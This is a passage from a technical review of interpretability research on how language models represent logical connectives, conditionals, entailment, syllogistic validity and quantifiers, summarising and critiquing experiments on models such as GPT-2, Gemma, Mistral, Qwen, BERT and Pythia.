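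The researchers first looked for the final answer and found a place in layer 7 where DAS reached an IIA of 0.78. They then grouped the inputs according to which patches worked. Patches between two inputs usually succeeded if "a and b" had the same value in both, and usually failed otherwise. This suggests that the location held only c. If so, copying it would give the wrong result only when c was false in the source prompt and the value of "a and b" differed between the two prompts. Since a, b and c were each true half the time, this happens with probability

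½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ ≈ 0.19

which would give an IIA of about 0.81, close to the observed value. A second search found "a and b" almost perfectly at a later token in the same layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the network uses the first formula. Their evidence supports this, though ruling out the second would also require a search for "a or c" that fails.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on all 64 expressions that join two truth values with "and" or "or", with optional negations of each value and of the whole expression. The network could evaluate each expression from the inside out, or it could first apply De Morgan's laws, turning "not (A and B)" into "not A or not B", and so use a different connective from the one in the prompt.

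Neither algorithm fitted the network well at layer 10. Each variable alone gave perfect results on less than half of the inputs, while a combined hypothesis covered 88 per cent. Under this hypothesis, the layer still holds the first inner negation separately for some inputs, but for others it has already applied both that negation and the outer one to the first truth value. The layer may therefore be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. This result is tentative because DAS searched for 256-dimensional spaces, while the activations for 64 inputs span at most 64 dimensions, so the search could easily have fitted individual inputs.

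The appendix to *A Implies B* gives the most detailed account of how a network processes the connective. Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer without MLPs on a longer version of their problem. The model reached 100 per cent accuracy, which shows that attention alone can handle "and" and "or". A linear probe identified the connective with more than 95 per cent accuracy after the first layer and more than 98 per cent after the second.

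After the second layer, the network had also begun to use the connective to determine which truth value to look for. A probe trained to predict the first fact of the answer always predicted a false fact for "and" and a true one for "or", though not necessarily one from the rule in question. Two heads in the third layer supplied the variables that the rule depends on, and the network combined these with the truth value to give the right answer.

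To check that the third layer relies on this information, the researchers replaced the second layer's output at the answer position with its output from the same problem with the other connective. Accuracy fell from 100 to 70.9 per cent. A complete switch from "and" to "or" would lower it only to about 50 per cent. If facts are true half the time, the two relevant facts have the same truth value in half of the problems, and either fact is then an acceptable start to the answer with both connectives. The gap between 70.9 and 50 per cent suggests that the third layer also gets information about the connective from other positions.

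In a single attention layer, exclusive "or" requires more heads than "and" or inclusive "or". *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) proves that one attention head without an MLP can learn to compute "and" or "or" over a chosen subset of its inputs. One training step is enough if the training also supervises intermediate results, but learning from the final answers alone is hard. One head can compute either operator because it averages its inputs, and applying a threshold to that average gives the answer. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) cites a proof that a single attention layer needs exactly n heads to compute whether an odd number of n inputs are true. Exclusive "or" is the case of two inputs, so it needs two heads. This limit doesn't apply directly to full-size models, which can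 also use their MLPs and later layers. It does fit the contrast with negation, since the truth of a sentence that may contain "not" is the exclusive "or" of whether "not" is present and whether the sentence without it is true.

A small network may have more than one complete description. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that a small network trained on exclusive "or" had several circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several interpretations that fitted those circuits.

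### From small networks to large models

The idea most likely to carry over is that a model uses the connective to determine which truth value decides the answer. Gemma-2-27B, like the three-layer network, has to begin its answer with a false fact for "and" and a true one for "or", and its logical-operator heads feed the heads that choose that fact. But nobody has shown that the logical-operator heads pass on the truth value to look for. The task may also encourage this strategy, because it requires a single decisive fact. A model that only had to answer yes or no could count the true facts instead.

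The pretrained models process problems in a different order from the three-layer network. The three-layer network forms a partial answer by its second layer and combines the search for facts with the writing of the proof. In the pretrained models, Hong and colleagues found that little of the relevant processing happened before the question appeared, and that separate groups of heads handled separate steps. Unlike a general model, a network trained only on logic problems can always predict what kind of question is coming.

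Small networks can also learn conjunction and disjunction without any words for them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether a formula can be made true. Variables inside the same brackets are implicitly joined by "or", and the brackets by "and". Such a network has to infer the operator from punctuation, so its mechanism may have little in common with one that processes the word "or" in a sentence.

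In logic, repeating an option changes nothing, so "France or Spain or Germany or France" means the same as "France or Spain or Germany". *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) reports that both people and language models accept such repetitions in ordinary English when the context gives the two mentions different roles. Patching the activation of the repeated word changed which continuation the models preferred, even though the word itself stayed the same. The models had tied each mention to its own context, which a representation of "or" as a plain set of options could not do.

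## Implication, and whether a conclusion follows

Implication can mean three things, and a model may manage one without the others. The first is a conditional, a sentence such as "If the alarm is on, the light is red", which can be true or false. The second is applying that conditional as a rule, which means inferring "The light is red" from "The alarm is on". The third is entailment. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are, even if none of them contains the word "if". For example, "All frogs are amphibians" and "All amphibians are animals" entail "All frogs are animals".

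A network could apply the alarm rule just by linking "alarm on" to "light red". That link alone would not be enough to work out what follows when the alarm is off. Nothing follows about the light's color, since the light may be red for some other reason. Concluding that the light is not red would be a mistake, which logicians call "denying the antecedent". That conclusion would be correct if the rule were "The light is red if and only if the alarm is on".

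| Second premise | Conclusion | Follows from "if A then B"? | Follows from "B if and only if A"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | yes | yes |
| not A | not B (denying the antecedent) | no | yes |
| B | A (affirming the consequent) | no | yes |
| not B | not A | yes | yes |

Only the two middle rows can show whether a model distinguishes "if" from "if and only if". Everyday speech often blurs the two, since listeners tend to assume that the stated condition is the only relevant one, according to *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). Someone who hears "If you finish your homework, you can watch a film" will usually infer that there is no film without the homework. But nobody who hears "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" infers that there is no pizza if they aren't hungry. A model that denies the antecedent may therefore have learned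 how people normally use "if".

### How Gemma-2-9B finds the rule it needs

The most detailed evidence on rule application comes from *A Implies B*, the study that found heads for "and" and "or" in Gemma-2-27B. It mainly analyzes the same kind of problem in the smaller Gemma-2-9B. In one example, the rules are "P or Q implies R" and "S implies T", with P true, Q false and S true. The model's proof should begin with "P" if the question is about R, and with "S" if it is about T.

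Hong and colleagues patched one attention head at a time between the two versions and identified 13 heads that matter for the choice between "P" and "S". They then patched the parts of each head separately: the query vector at the current token and the key vectors at earlier ones, which together set the attention weights, and the value vectors, which hold the information that the head copies. The results suggested four families, listed here with the attention of one head from each:

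| Family | Heads | Reads from | Attention in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | the "R" in the question | over 85% on the "R" that ends "P or Q implies R" |
| Rule-moving | 3 | the colon before the answer | about 50% on the "R" in the question |
| Fact-processing | 4 | the colon | about 60% on "P is true" |
| Decision | 2 | the colon | about 80% on the variable "P" |

The rule-locating heads start from the variable in the question and find the rule that ends with it. Their query vectors had a large effect, as expected if the question determines where they attend. In the rule-moving heads, only the value vectors mattered. These heads attend to the same place whatever the question is, and pass on what the locating heads stored there. The fact-processing and decision heads, like the rule-locating heads, depend on their query vectors, so the information that reaches the colon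 determines which fact and which variable they attend to.

To check the first step, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer, and inserted the key vectors from the reordered rules into the original run. This should make rule-locating heads attend to the wrong rule, and the keys with the largest effects belonged mostly to those heads.

### Removing each family, and the same task in Mistral

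Hong and colleagues also tested whether the 13 heads were enough. They ran the original prompt but fixed all the other heads, from the question onwards, to their outputs on the prompt that asks about T. On their scale, 1 is the model's normal preference for "P" over "S", and −1 is an equally strong preference for "S".

| Heads that run normally | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
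| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The 13 heads recover 94 per cent of the normal preference in Gemma, and removing any one family of these heads eliminates most or all of that preference. But the MLPs ran freely throughout the test, so it doesn't show that the heads could do the task without them.

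The fact-processing heads seem to matter least, possibly because the test compares "P" with "S", which belong to different rules. A model that finds the right rule will prefer "P" even if it ignores the facts. It could even wrongly answer "Q" without lowering its score. The 94 per cent is therefore mainly evidence that the heads select the right rule. To test the use of facts, Hong and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they swapped the truth values of P and Q, so that the proof should begin with "Q". Patching the keys of some fact-processing heads then moved the answer in the expected direction. In Mistral-7B, one group of keys in layer 16 produced about 34 per cent of the full change.

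Mistral's circuit has 14 heads in the same four families, and some are more selective than Gemma's. Head 9 in layer 12 puts 93 per cent of its attention on the last variable of the relevant rule. Head 11 in layer 13, a rule-moving head, puts 54 per cent on the variable in the question and about 5 per cent on the next most attended token. Both models reuse their rule-locating and decision heads when they write out the rule in the next part of the proof. The similarity is notable because different companies trained the models, but Hong and colleagues point out that there is no rigorous way to measure how alike two circuits are.

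The three-layer networks trained only on this kind of problem work differently. Each problem contains one chain of simple rules, such as "S implies T", and one chain with "and" or "or". At the variable in the question, the second layer produces a signal that indicates which chain the question is about. If it is the simple chain, the third layer puts over 90 per cent of its attention on that variable, where the answer is already available. If it is the other chain, the third layer puts less than 5 per cent there and attends to the rules and facts instead.

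The researchers averaged this signal over 1,000 questions about simple chains. When they subtracted it from such questions, the network consistently began the correct proof for the other chain instead. Adding the signal to questions about the other chain redirected the attention, but the network failed to give the simple chain's answer in over 90 per cent of cases, probably because the answer was not there to copy. A probe could read that answer with 97 per cent accuracy when the question required it, but with at most 33 per cent accuracy otherwise. The small network had learned to switch between two cases, which is enough when every problem contains exactly one chain of each type. The heads in Gemma and Mistral instead search for the particular rule.

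### Rule lookup and the meaning of "implies"

Every rule in these experiments contains the word "implies". Three of Gemma's rule-locating heads put some attention on it, but they might attend in the same way to "if and only if", or to any other word in that position. The experiments show how the models look up a rule, but not whether they represent implication as a one-way relation.

Replacing "implies" with "if and only if" would not be enough to show whether a model distinguishes them, because Hong and colleagues analyse the first word of the proof. Suppose S is false and the question is about T. Both correct proofs begin by stating that S is false, but the proof from "S implies T" ends with "undetermined", while the proof from "T if and only if S" ends with "false". A researcher would have to patch activations just before the final word and check whether "undetermined" changes to "false".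 In addition, S is always true in the test problems for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral, so denying the antecedent never arises there for the simple rule, although the worked examples in the prompt can include it.

The design also limits a second conclusion. Hong and colleagues call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit becomes active only once the question appears. But in the main experiment, the two prompts are identical up to the variable in the question, so patching could not have revealed any earlier processing of the rules. The researchers acknowledge that earlier layers may process the rules and facts considerably before the circuit uses them, and some of that processing could concern the meaning of "implies".

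Apparently no interpretability study has yet compared "if" with "if and only if" directly.

### Conditional behaviour without a symbol for "if"

A network can also follow a conditional rule that appears nowhere in its input. Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, built such rules into Mistral 7B Instruct by hand. Each rule needs two vectors. The first, c, separates inputs that meet a condition from inputs that don't, and the second, s, pushes the model towards a behaviour. In a middle layer, the modified model adds

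s if c · h > b, and nothing otherwise

to the residual stream, where h is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and b is a threshold. Both vectors come from differences between average activations, so the method needs no gradient-based training.

One rule made the model reason step by step if the input was a maths problem. Its answers to maths problems grew from an average of 133 tokens to 150, while its other answers stayed at about 48. Adding s to every input lengthened the other answers to 100 tokens and made the model no more accurate on the maths than the rule did. A rule for refusing harmful requests, built from 100 examples, raised accuracy from 61.7 to 85.0 per cent on a mixture of harmless prompts and harmful ones worded to make the model comply. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar condition to make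 a model refuse requests on chosen topics.

Neither method needs a representation of "if". A probe could find the condition and the behaviour in the activations, but the link between them is in the added component. The basic rule implements "if" and leaves the model alone when the condition is absent, so the behaviour may still occur for other reasons. Kalajdzievski also tested a two-sided version, which implements "if and only if" by suppressing the behaviour when the condition is absent. With that rule, denying the antecedent would be a valid inference.

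These circuits show that conditional behaviour is possible without a symbol for "if", but they don't show that trained models work this way. They also differ from the rules in *A Implies B*, which are new in each prompt. The weights can't contain "S implies T" in advance, so the model has to use its activations to track which variable implies which.

### The syllogism circuit in GPT-2

Early research on entailment used older, smaller models. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters. They gave it syllogisms, arguments with two premises about three terms, and left out the last word: "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is "C". A likely wrong answer is "B", because "B" followed "A are" earlier in the text.

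According to Kim and colleagues, the model first makes this mistake and then corrects it:

1. Early attention heads find the earlier "A are" and promote "B", the word that came after it.
2. Other heads register that "B", the middle term, has occurred twice.
3. At "C", head 10 in layer 11 attends to the second "B" and writes a vector that lowers the score of "B".
4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the preference shifts from "B" to "C".

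Part of the evidence for step 3 comes from the logit lens, which showed that the head lowered the score of whichever letter it attended to, across all 26 letters. Removing the circuit's heads reduced performance on arguments with letters, and keeping only those heads restored it. The same was true when numbers replaced the letters, or "Each … is" replaced "All … are".

The circuit gives the right answer to valid arguments without having to check that they are valid. In "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", the middle term also occurs twice, and suppressing it would favour "C", which doesn't follow. The completion task contained only valid arguments, so it couldn't expose this mistake. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism involves no general logical primitives.

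They also tested 15 valid forms of syllogism, comparing the right answer with the middle term, so that guessing would score 50 per cent. They summarise the result as successful transfer to every form on which the model was at least 60 per cent accurate. Dividing the forms by whether they contain a negation fits the results better:

| Form of syllogism | Number | Model's accuracy | Circuit necessary and sufficient |
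|---|---|---|---|
| Only "all" and "some" | 5 | 43–84% | 5 |
| With "no" or "some … not" | 10 | 4–59% | 0 |

With real words, the circuit alone restored most of the model's performance when the premises were true but not when they were false, as in "All animals are blue", so other heads must have contributed. To test for the influence of world knowledge, the researchers changed the first term, A, which should make no difference to whether "C" or "B" is right. This lowered the model's preference for the right answer by an average of 0.66 with real words and 0.00 with letters. The effect with real words varied widely between arguments (standard deviation 1.27).

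Similar suppression appeared in larger GPT-2 models, in Llama 3.2 1B and in some Pythia models, while Qwen2.5 models applied it at the last token instead. The pattern does not guarantee good reasoning, since Pythia-1B had it but chose the right letter only 30 per cent of the time.

### Valid and invalid arguments in newer models

To test entailment itself, a researcher has to include invalid arguments. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) did so in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, using all four forms from the table at the start of this section. Their 10,720 arguments came from 14 families of templates, which include statements with "if" and statements with "all", and used both ordinary and invented words. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B had to answer 1 if the conclusion necessarily followed and 2 if it didn't.

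Both models were highly accurate. A model that treated every rule as "if and only if" would have accepted all four forms and been right half the time, so these models treat the rules as one-directional when the instructions ask for logical validity. The instructions may matter, because they discourage the everyday reading of "if".

Validity in this design depends on both which part of the rule the second premise mentions and whether the premise affirms or denies that part. These two facts combine in an exclusive-or, the same structure that determines the truth of a negated sentence. Linear probes detected validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma, so each model had combined the two facts by then.

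Kean and Boix-Adsera then looked for the smallest subspace that the models need for this task. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation h at every token with

h_new = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is an average activation from unrelated text and the columns of U span the subspace. This keeps the variation inside the subspace and removes everything else. They trained U so that the model's answers changed as little as possible, and then tested it on new arguments. They also did the reverse, removing only the subspace and keeping the rest.

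When only two dimensions were kept at layer 22 of Qwen, or one at layer 21 of Gemma, the models still judged whether arguments were valid about as well as before, but did badly on general knowledge, working memory and arithmetic. Removing only these dimensions reduced validity judgements to chance and largely spared the other tasks. The result also held for invented words and for three families of templates that the researchers had left out of the training. Some of the other tasks also used the answers 1 and 2, so these dimensions are not just a general switch between those answers.

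The experiment is strong evidence that the models use a compact representation of whether a conclusion follows, but it doesn't locate the steps that produce it. This interpretation is more modest than Kean and Boix-Adsera's "core machinery for logic", and it fits the results better. One number per token is enough to hold a verdict, "valid" or "invalid", but leaves little room for two premises and a conclusion. If a model can lose everything else at layer 21 and still answer correctly, it has probably done most of the reasoning already. More dimensions were needed in earlier layers, where the model would still have to keep the premises.

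### Validity and plausibility

Invented words prevent a model from using its beliefs about the world. With real words, these beliefs often affect the answer. "All frogs are animals. Some animals are green. Therefore, some frogs are green" is invalid, but its conclusion is true, and both people and models are inclined to accept it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this tendency with 1,280 syllogisms in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. These are the accuracies of two of them when they answered without writing out any reasoning:

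| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 97.1% |

Belief and logic agree in the first and last rows and conflict in the other two. The content effect is the average accuracy where they agree minus the average where they conflict. It was 0.348 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.213 for Qwen3-14B, and fell to 0.096 and 0.014 when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

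Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for vectors that represent validity and plausibility. For validity, they took the activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted the average for arguments the model classified as invalid from the average for those it classified as valid. For plausibility, they did the same with single statements the model classified as true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector reversed nearly all of the model's answers on the matching task.

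The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, so one accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the other's squared length. Each could also reverse answers on the other task in some late layers. The validity vector was much less similar to vectors for whether a request is harmless (−0.12 to −0.17) or whether one term is more general than another (0.10 to 0.13).

Some of this overlap could reflect approval in general rather than logic. "Valid" and "true" both approve what the prompt says, and the vectors come from just before the model gives its verdict. The two comparison tasks don't rule this out, because neither requires the model to judge whether a claim or an argument is correct. Judging whether a sum is correct, or whether a sentence is grammatical, would be a better comparison.

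Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the vectors were more similar. But when models reasoned step by step, the content effect was much smaller even though the vectors were about as similar. Similarity at the final token therefore can't fully explain the effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest following the two representations through the whole written chain of reasoning.

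They also tried to separate validity from plausibility by adding a vector that leads from the average activation on the plausibility task to the average on the validity task. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 per cent. Overall accuracy is the average of the four rows in the table, so we can work out that accuracy rose from about 64 to 79 per cent where belief and logic conflict, and fell from 99 to about 86 per cent where they agree. The model's errors were therefore more evenly spread but only slightly less common. For Qwen3-14B, the reported accuracy rose from 86.5 to 96.70 per cent. The second figure may be a reporting error, because it is identical to the model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

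In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues tried a related intervention on smaller models, using about 16,000 syllogisms. Probes detected validity best about three-quarters of the way through the network. At that depth, they took the average activation for arguments that a model judged correctly, subtracted the average for those it judged wrongly, and added a multiple of the resulting vector to new activations. Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. The vector therefore seems to have mainly changed how likely the models were to answer "valid", rather than improving their reasoning in general.

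In Llama 3.2 3B, no fixed multiple of the vector worked better than no steering. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the sign separately for each argument. They found the labelled examples whose activations were closest to the argument's, took a majority vote of their validity labels, and steered the model towards that answer. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent, so the activations contain information about validity that the model's answers often don't reflect. It is unclear how abstract this information is, because the arguments come from a fixed list of forms. An argument's nearest neighbours may simply have the same arrangement of "all", "some" and "no".

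The fixed vectors gave mixed results on other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose from 53.6 to 56.4 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B but fell from 62.2 to 52.2 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. Yet steering had nearly eliminated the content effect on syllogisms in both models.

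## Quantifiers: all, some and none

Quantifiers relate sets, such as the set of dogs and the set of things that ran, whereas "and" and "or" combine the truth values of whole sentences. A sentence with two quantifiers can also have two meanings, depending on which quantifier has scope over the other. In "Some baker made every cake", a single baker made all the cakes if "some" has scope over "every", but each cake may have had a different baker if "every" has scope over "some".

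The choice of quantifier also determines which inferences are safe. "No dog ran" entails "no poodle ran", because all poodles are dogs. "Some dog ran" does not entail "some poodle ran", because the dog may have been a beagle, but the inference in the other direction is safe. Linguists call this property monotonicity. A position in a sentence is downward monotone if a more specific term can safely replace a more general one there, and upward monotone if a more general term can safely replace a more specific one. Each quantifier has two such positions, one for each set:

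| Quantifier | First set ("dog") | Second set ("ran") | Safe inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | downward | upward | All dogs ran fast, so all poodles ran. |
| some | upward | upward | Some poodle ran fast, so some dog ran. |
| no | downward | downward | No dog ran, so no poodle ran fast. |
| not all | upward | downward | Not all poodles ran, so not all dogs ran fast. |

In a sentence with "all", the noun can validly be replaced with a more specific term and the predicate with a more general one, so a model can't handle "all" by giving the word a single label, "up" or "down".

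"Not" also reverses the direction of safe inferences. "Ran fast" entails "ran", but "did not run" entails "did not run fast". Two reversals cancel, so "It is not true that no poodle ran" entails "It is not true that no dog ran". Replacing a term is therefore safe when either the new term is more general or the number of reversals is odd, but not both. This is the same exclusive-or that determines whether a negated sentence is true.

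### Negation and word-level entailment in BERT

Interpretability research on monotonicity predates the current generation of models. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied the reversal caused by "not" in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Unlike the models behind today's chatbots, BERT lets each word attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

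They made 2,678 pairs of sentences by replacing one noun with a more general or more specific one. In 1,202 of the pairs, "not" applied to the noun. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not the reverse. The model had to label each pair "entailment" or "neutral", where "neutral" means that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

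After training on a standard entailment dataset, BERT was right on 94.4 per cent of the pairs without negation and on 2.2 per cent of those with it. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so BERT almost always gave the answer that would have been right without "not". The dataset did little to train it otherwise, since only 38 examples had negation in both sentences. Adding a second dataset with about 18,000 such examples barely changed the result. Further training on some of the new negated pairs raised accuracy to 90 per cent on negated pairs with other nouns.

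Geiger and colleagues then asked whether the retrained model followed a short algorithm:

1. Find out which of the two nouns is more general.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse that relation.
3. Answer "entailment" if the resulting relation runs from the first sentence to the second, and "neutral" otherwise.

They tested this with interchange interventions that should copy the noun relation from one pair of sentences into another. This is one such swap:

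| Pair | First noun is | "Not" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: not holding plants / not holding flowers | more general | yes | entailment |
| Source: saw an elm / saw a tree | more specific | no | entailment |
| Base with the noun relation from the source | more specific | yes | neutral |

The original answers are the same, so an activation that held only the answer would leave "entailment" in place.

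The researchers chose the most promising of 36 locations, the replaced noun in the second sentence at layer 3. They made about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples, and searched for groups of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer. The four groups they report contain 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The largest is less than 4 per cent of the dataset, and all four together are about 9 per cent.

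The criterion is strict because a group of 98 needs more than 9,500 correct swaps, and one failure disqualifies it. The search was approximate and covered only one location, so larger groups may exist. If every swap had produced a random answer, the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples would be below one in 100 million. This is a weak baseline, because a trained network doesn't answer at random and a swap between two examples with the same noun relation counts as correct if it changes nothing. The largest group contained only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the dataset, so the algorithm may describe how BERT handled certain families of words better than how it handled negation in general.

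### A tree-shaped algorithm for several quantifiers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to pairs of sentences such as "Every baker eats no bread". The subject and object each had one of four quantifiers ("every", "not every", "some" or "no"), and the sentences could also contain adjectives, an adverb and "does not". The model had to decide whether the first sentence in each pair entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither.

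The proposed algorithm works through both sentences together, from the smallest phrases to the largest:

1. Compare the words in matching positions.
2. Combine each adjective with its noun and the adverb with the verb. For example, "angry baker" is more specific than "baker".
3. Combine the relation between the verb phrases with the relation between the object phrases, using the two object quantifiers.
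4. Adjust the result if either sentence contains "does not".
5. Combine this with the relation between the subject phrases, using the two subject quantifiers. The result is the relation between the whole sentences.

These steps form a tree, with the words as leaves and the answer at the root. Monotonicity determines how a relation changes as it passes a quantifier. For example, the dataset labels "Every baker eats no bread" and "No angry baker eats no bread" as contradictory. The first position of "every" is downward monotone, so the first sentence entails that every angry baker eats no bread, which conflicts with the second. The label is correct only if angry bakers exist, because under the standard set definitions both sentences could be true if there were none.

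After fine-tuning, BERT reached 88.5 per cent accuracy on new examples. An LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time, reached 46.3 per cent. The researchers then swapped activations to test the variables in the tree. Here the variable is the relation between the subjects:

| Pair | First subject is | Quantifiers | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: Every baker sings / Every happy baker sings | more general | every, every | entailment |
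| Source: Some happy baker sings / No baker sings | more specific | some, no | contradiction |
| Base with the subject relation from the source | more specific | every, every | neutral |

A patch with no effect would leave "entailment", and a patch that copied the answer would produce "contradiction". Only the hypothesised variable predicts "neutral". (The published illustration has "some" in the second sentence of the base and also predicts "neutral". But "Every happy baker sings" does entail "Some baker sings" if happy bakers exist, so "every" makes a cleaner example.)

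For each variable and location, Geiger and colleagues made swaps between all pairs of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly. They looked for the largest group in which every swap matched the algorithm and at least one changed the answer. They report that in BERT the algorithm held on "a significant number of examples" for almost every variable, while the groups in the LSTM were much smaller. They show the shares only as bars in a chart, so it is hard to say how much of BERT's behaviour the algorithm explains.

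Probes could decode the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location tested, but the swaps worked at only a few. They worked best at layer 4, on the adjective position in the first sentence. Probes revealed almost nothing about the quantifiers themselves, because four quantifiers form only 16 pairs and a probe could memorise random labels for them as easily as it learned the real ones. Control tasks for any operator that only a few words express are likely to have the same problem.

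The researchers tested the variables one at a time, so the results don't show that BERT used the whole tree on any one set of examples. They had also taught BERT the tree by including in its training data pairs of matching phrases, such as the two subjects, labelled with the relation between them. Without these pairs, accuracy fell to 54.5 per cent. The study is therefore better evidence that a transformer can learn a tree-shaped algorithm than that ordinary training on text produces one.

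### The same approach in models without fine-tuning

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested a simpler algorithm in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini without training them on the task. A prompt might state "John did not visit PlaceA" and ask whether "John visited PlaceA" is true, false or impossible to determine. The algorithm calculates

r = m · p₁ · p₂

where m is 1 if the two sentences describe the same event and 0 if they don't, and p₁ and p₂ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The answer is "true" if r is 1, "false" if it is −1 and "cannot be determined" if it is 0.

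The researchers used DAS to look for these variables in 64-dimensional subspaces. On the hardest of several control tests, IIA for the polarity of the claim in question reached 88.1 per cent in Qwen and 77.0 per cent in Phi. For the polarity of the stated assumption, it reached 70.2 per cent in Qwen and 68.3 per cent in Phi. A patch that copied the answer would fail some of the control tests. Studies of truth directions lack a test in which a researcher changes whether a sentence is negated and leaves its core claim alone, and this experiment comes close to one.

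The algorithm works because the subjects are names. "John visited Paris" and "John did not visit Paris" can't both be true, so opposite polarities mean "false". But "Some student visited Paris" and "Some student did not visit Paris" can both be true, because they may describe different students. When a quantifier replaces the name, the model must also account for scope, not just compare polarities. Doan and colleagues leave quantifier scope and monotonicity out of their hypothesis. They cite earlier interventions on monotonicity by Rozanova and colleagues, but those used models trained specifically for entailment.

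### "Any" and "ever"

Researchers can also study quantifiers through grammar, without asking a model to reason. "Nobody has ever left" is good English, but "Somebody has ever left" is not. Linguists call words such as "any" and "ever" negative polarity items, and say that a word such as "nobody" licenses them. As a rough rule, negative polarity items are acceptable in downward monotone positions. The rule explains why "every senator who had ever voted" is acceptable while "some senator who had ever voted" is not, although neither phrase contains a negation. Questions such as "Did the boy ever listen?" fit the rule less well.

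Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, looked for the licensing signal in the Pythia models, using pairs such as:

- "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "any"
- "The athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which can continue with "some"

They used a version of DAS that learns a single direction for each layer and word position, and measured the effect of each patch as

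ln [ (p_before(any) / p_before(some)) · (p_after(some) / p_after(any)) ]

when the patched sentence began with "No". Zero means that the patch changed nothing, and each additional unit means that the odds moved towards "some" by another factor of about 2.7.

In the final version of Pythia-1B, the signal moved from the start of the sentence to "that" in early layers, to "has" in middle layers and to "landed" in later layers. The signal reaches the last word because of the architecture, but its path through "that" and "has" is informative because the model could have bypassed them. In negated questions, information about "not" takes a similar route through words such as "the capital of".

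The model acquired this route early in training. At step 1,000, the signal appeared only at the beginning of the sentence and at the main verb. By step 2,000 it also passed through "has", and by step 3,000 through "that". The main parts of the route were therefore in place after about 2 per cent of the 143,000 training steps. Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanism develops in distinct stages, though checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can't show how sudden each change was.

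The size of the effects is less reliable than their location. As a control, the researchers replaced the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give" and trained DAS again. Averaged over all 29 grammatical tasks in Pythia-1B, DAS originally had about three times the effect of directions from linear probes (10.74 against 3.66). After the researchers subtracted the effect on the control words, DAS scored lower than the probes (3.34 against 4.24). DAS also found effects in an untrained model. But the two methods largely agreed on which words mattered in each layer, which supports the route through the sentence.

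The contrast between "No" and "The" also can't separate quantification from negation, because a general marker of negation would have the same effect. A pair such as "all" and "some" avoids this problem, since neither word is negative.

### One licensing signal or several

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, argued that networks use monotonicity to recognise where words like "any" and "ever" can appear. They trained LSTM networks on Wikipedia text and gave them nine kinds of sentences, including pairs with "no" and "some" and pairs with "every" and "some". They then trained linear probes on the activation just before "any" or "ever" to tell downward monotone positions from upward ones. Probes trained on all nine kinds were 97 per cent accurate.

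They then trained the probes on eight kinds and tested them on the ninth. They also tested whether the networks gave "any" or "ever" a higher probability in the right sentence of each pair, and repeated both tests after removing some sentences from the networks' own training text:

| Test | "No" | "Every" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on the other eight kinds | 97% | 78% |
| Same, in networks that had never seen "any", "ever" or similar words | 94% | 77% |
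| Network gives "any" or "ever" a higher probability in the right sentence | 93% | 79% |
| Same, in networks that had never seen such words in sentences of this kind | 89% | 69% |

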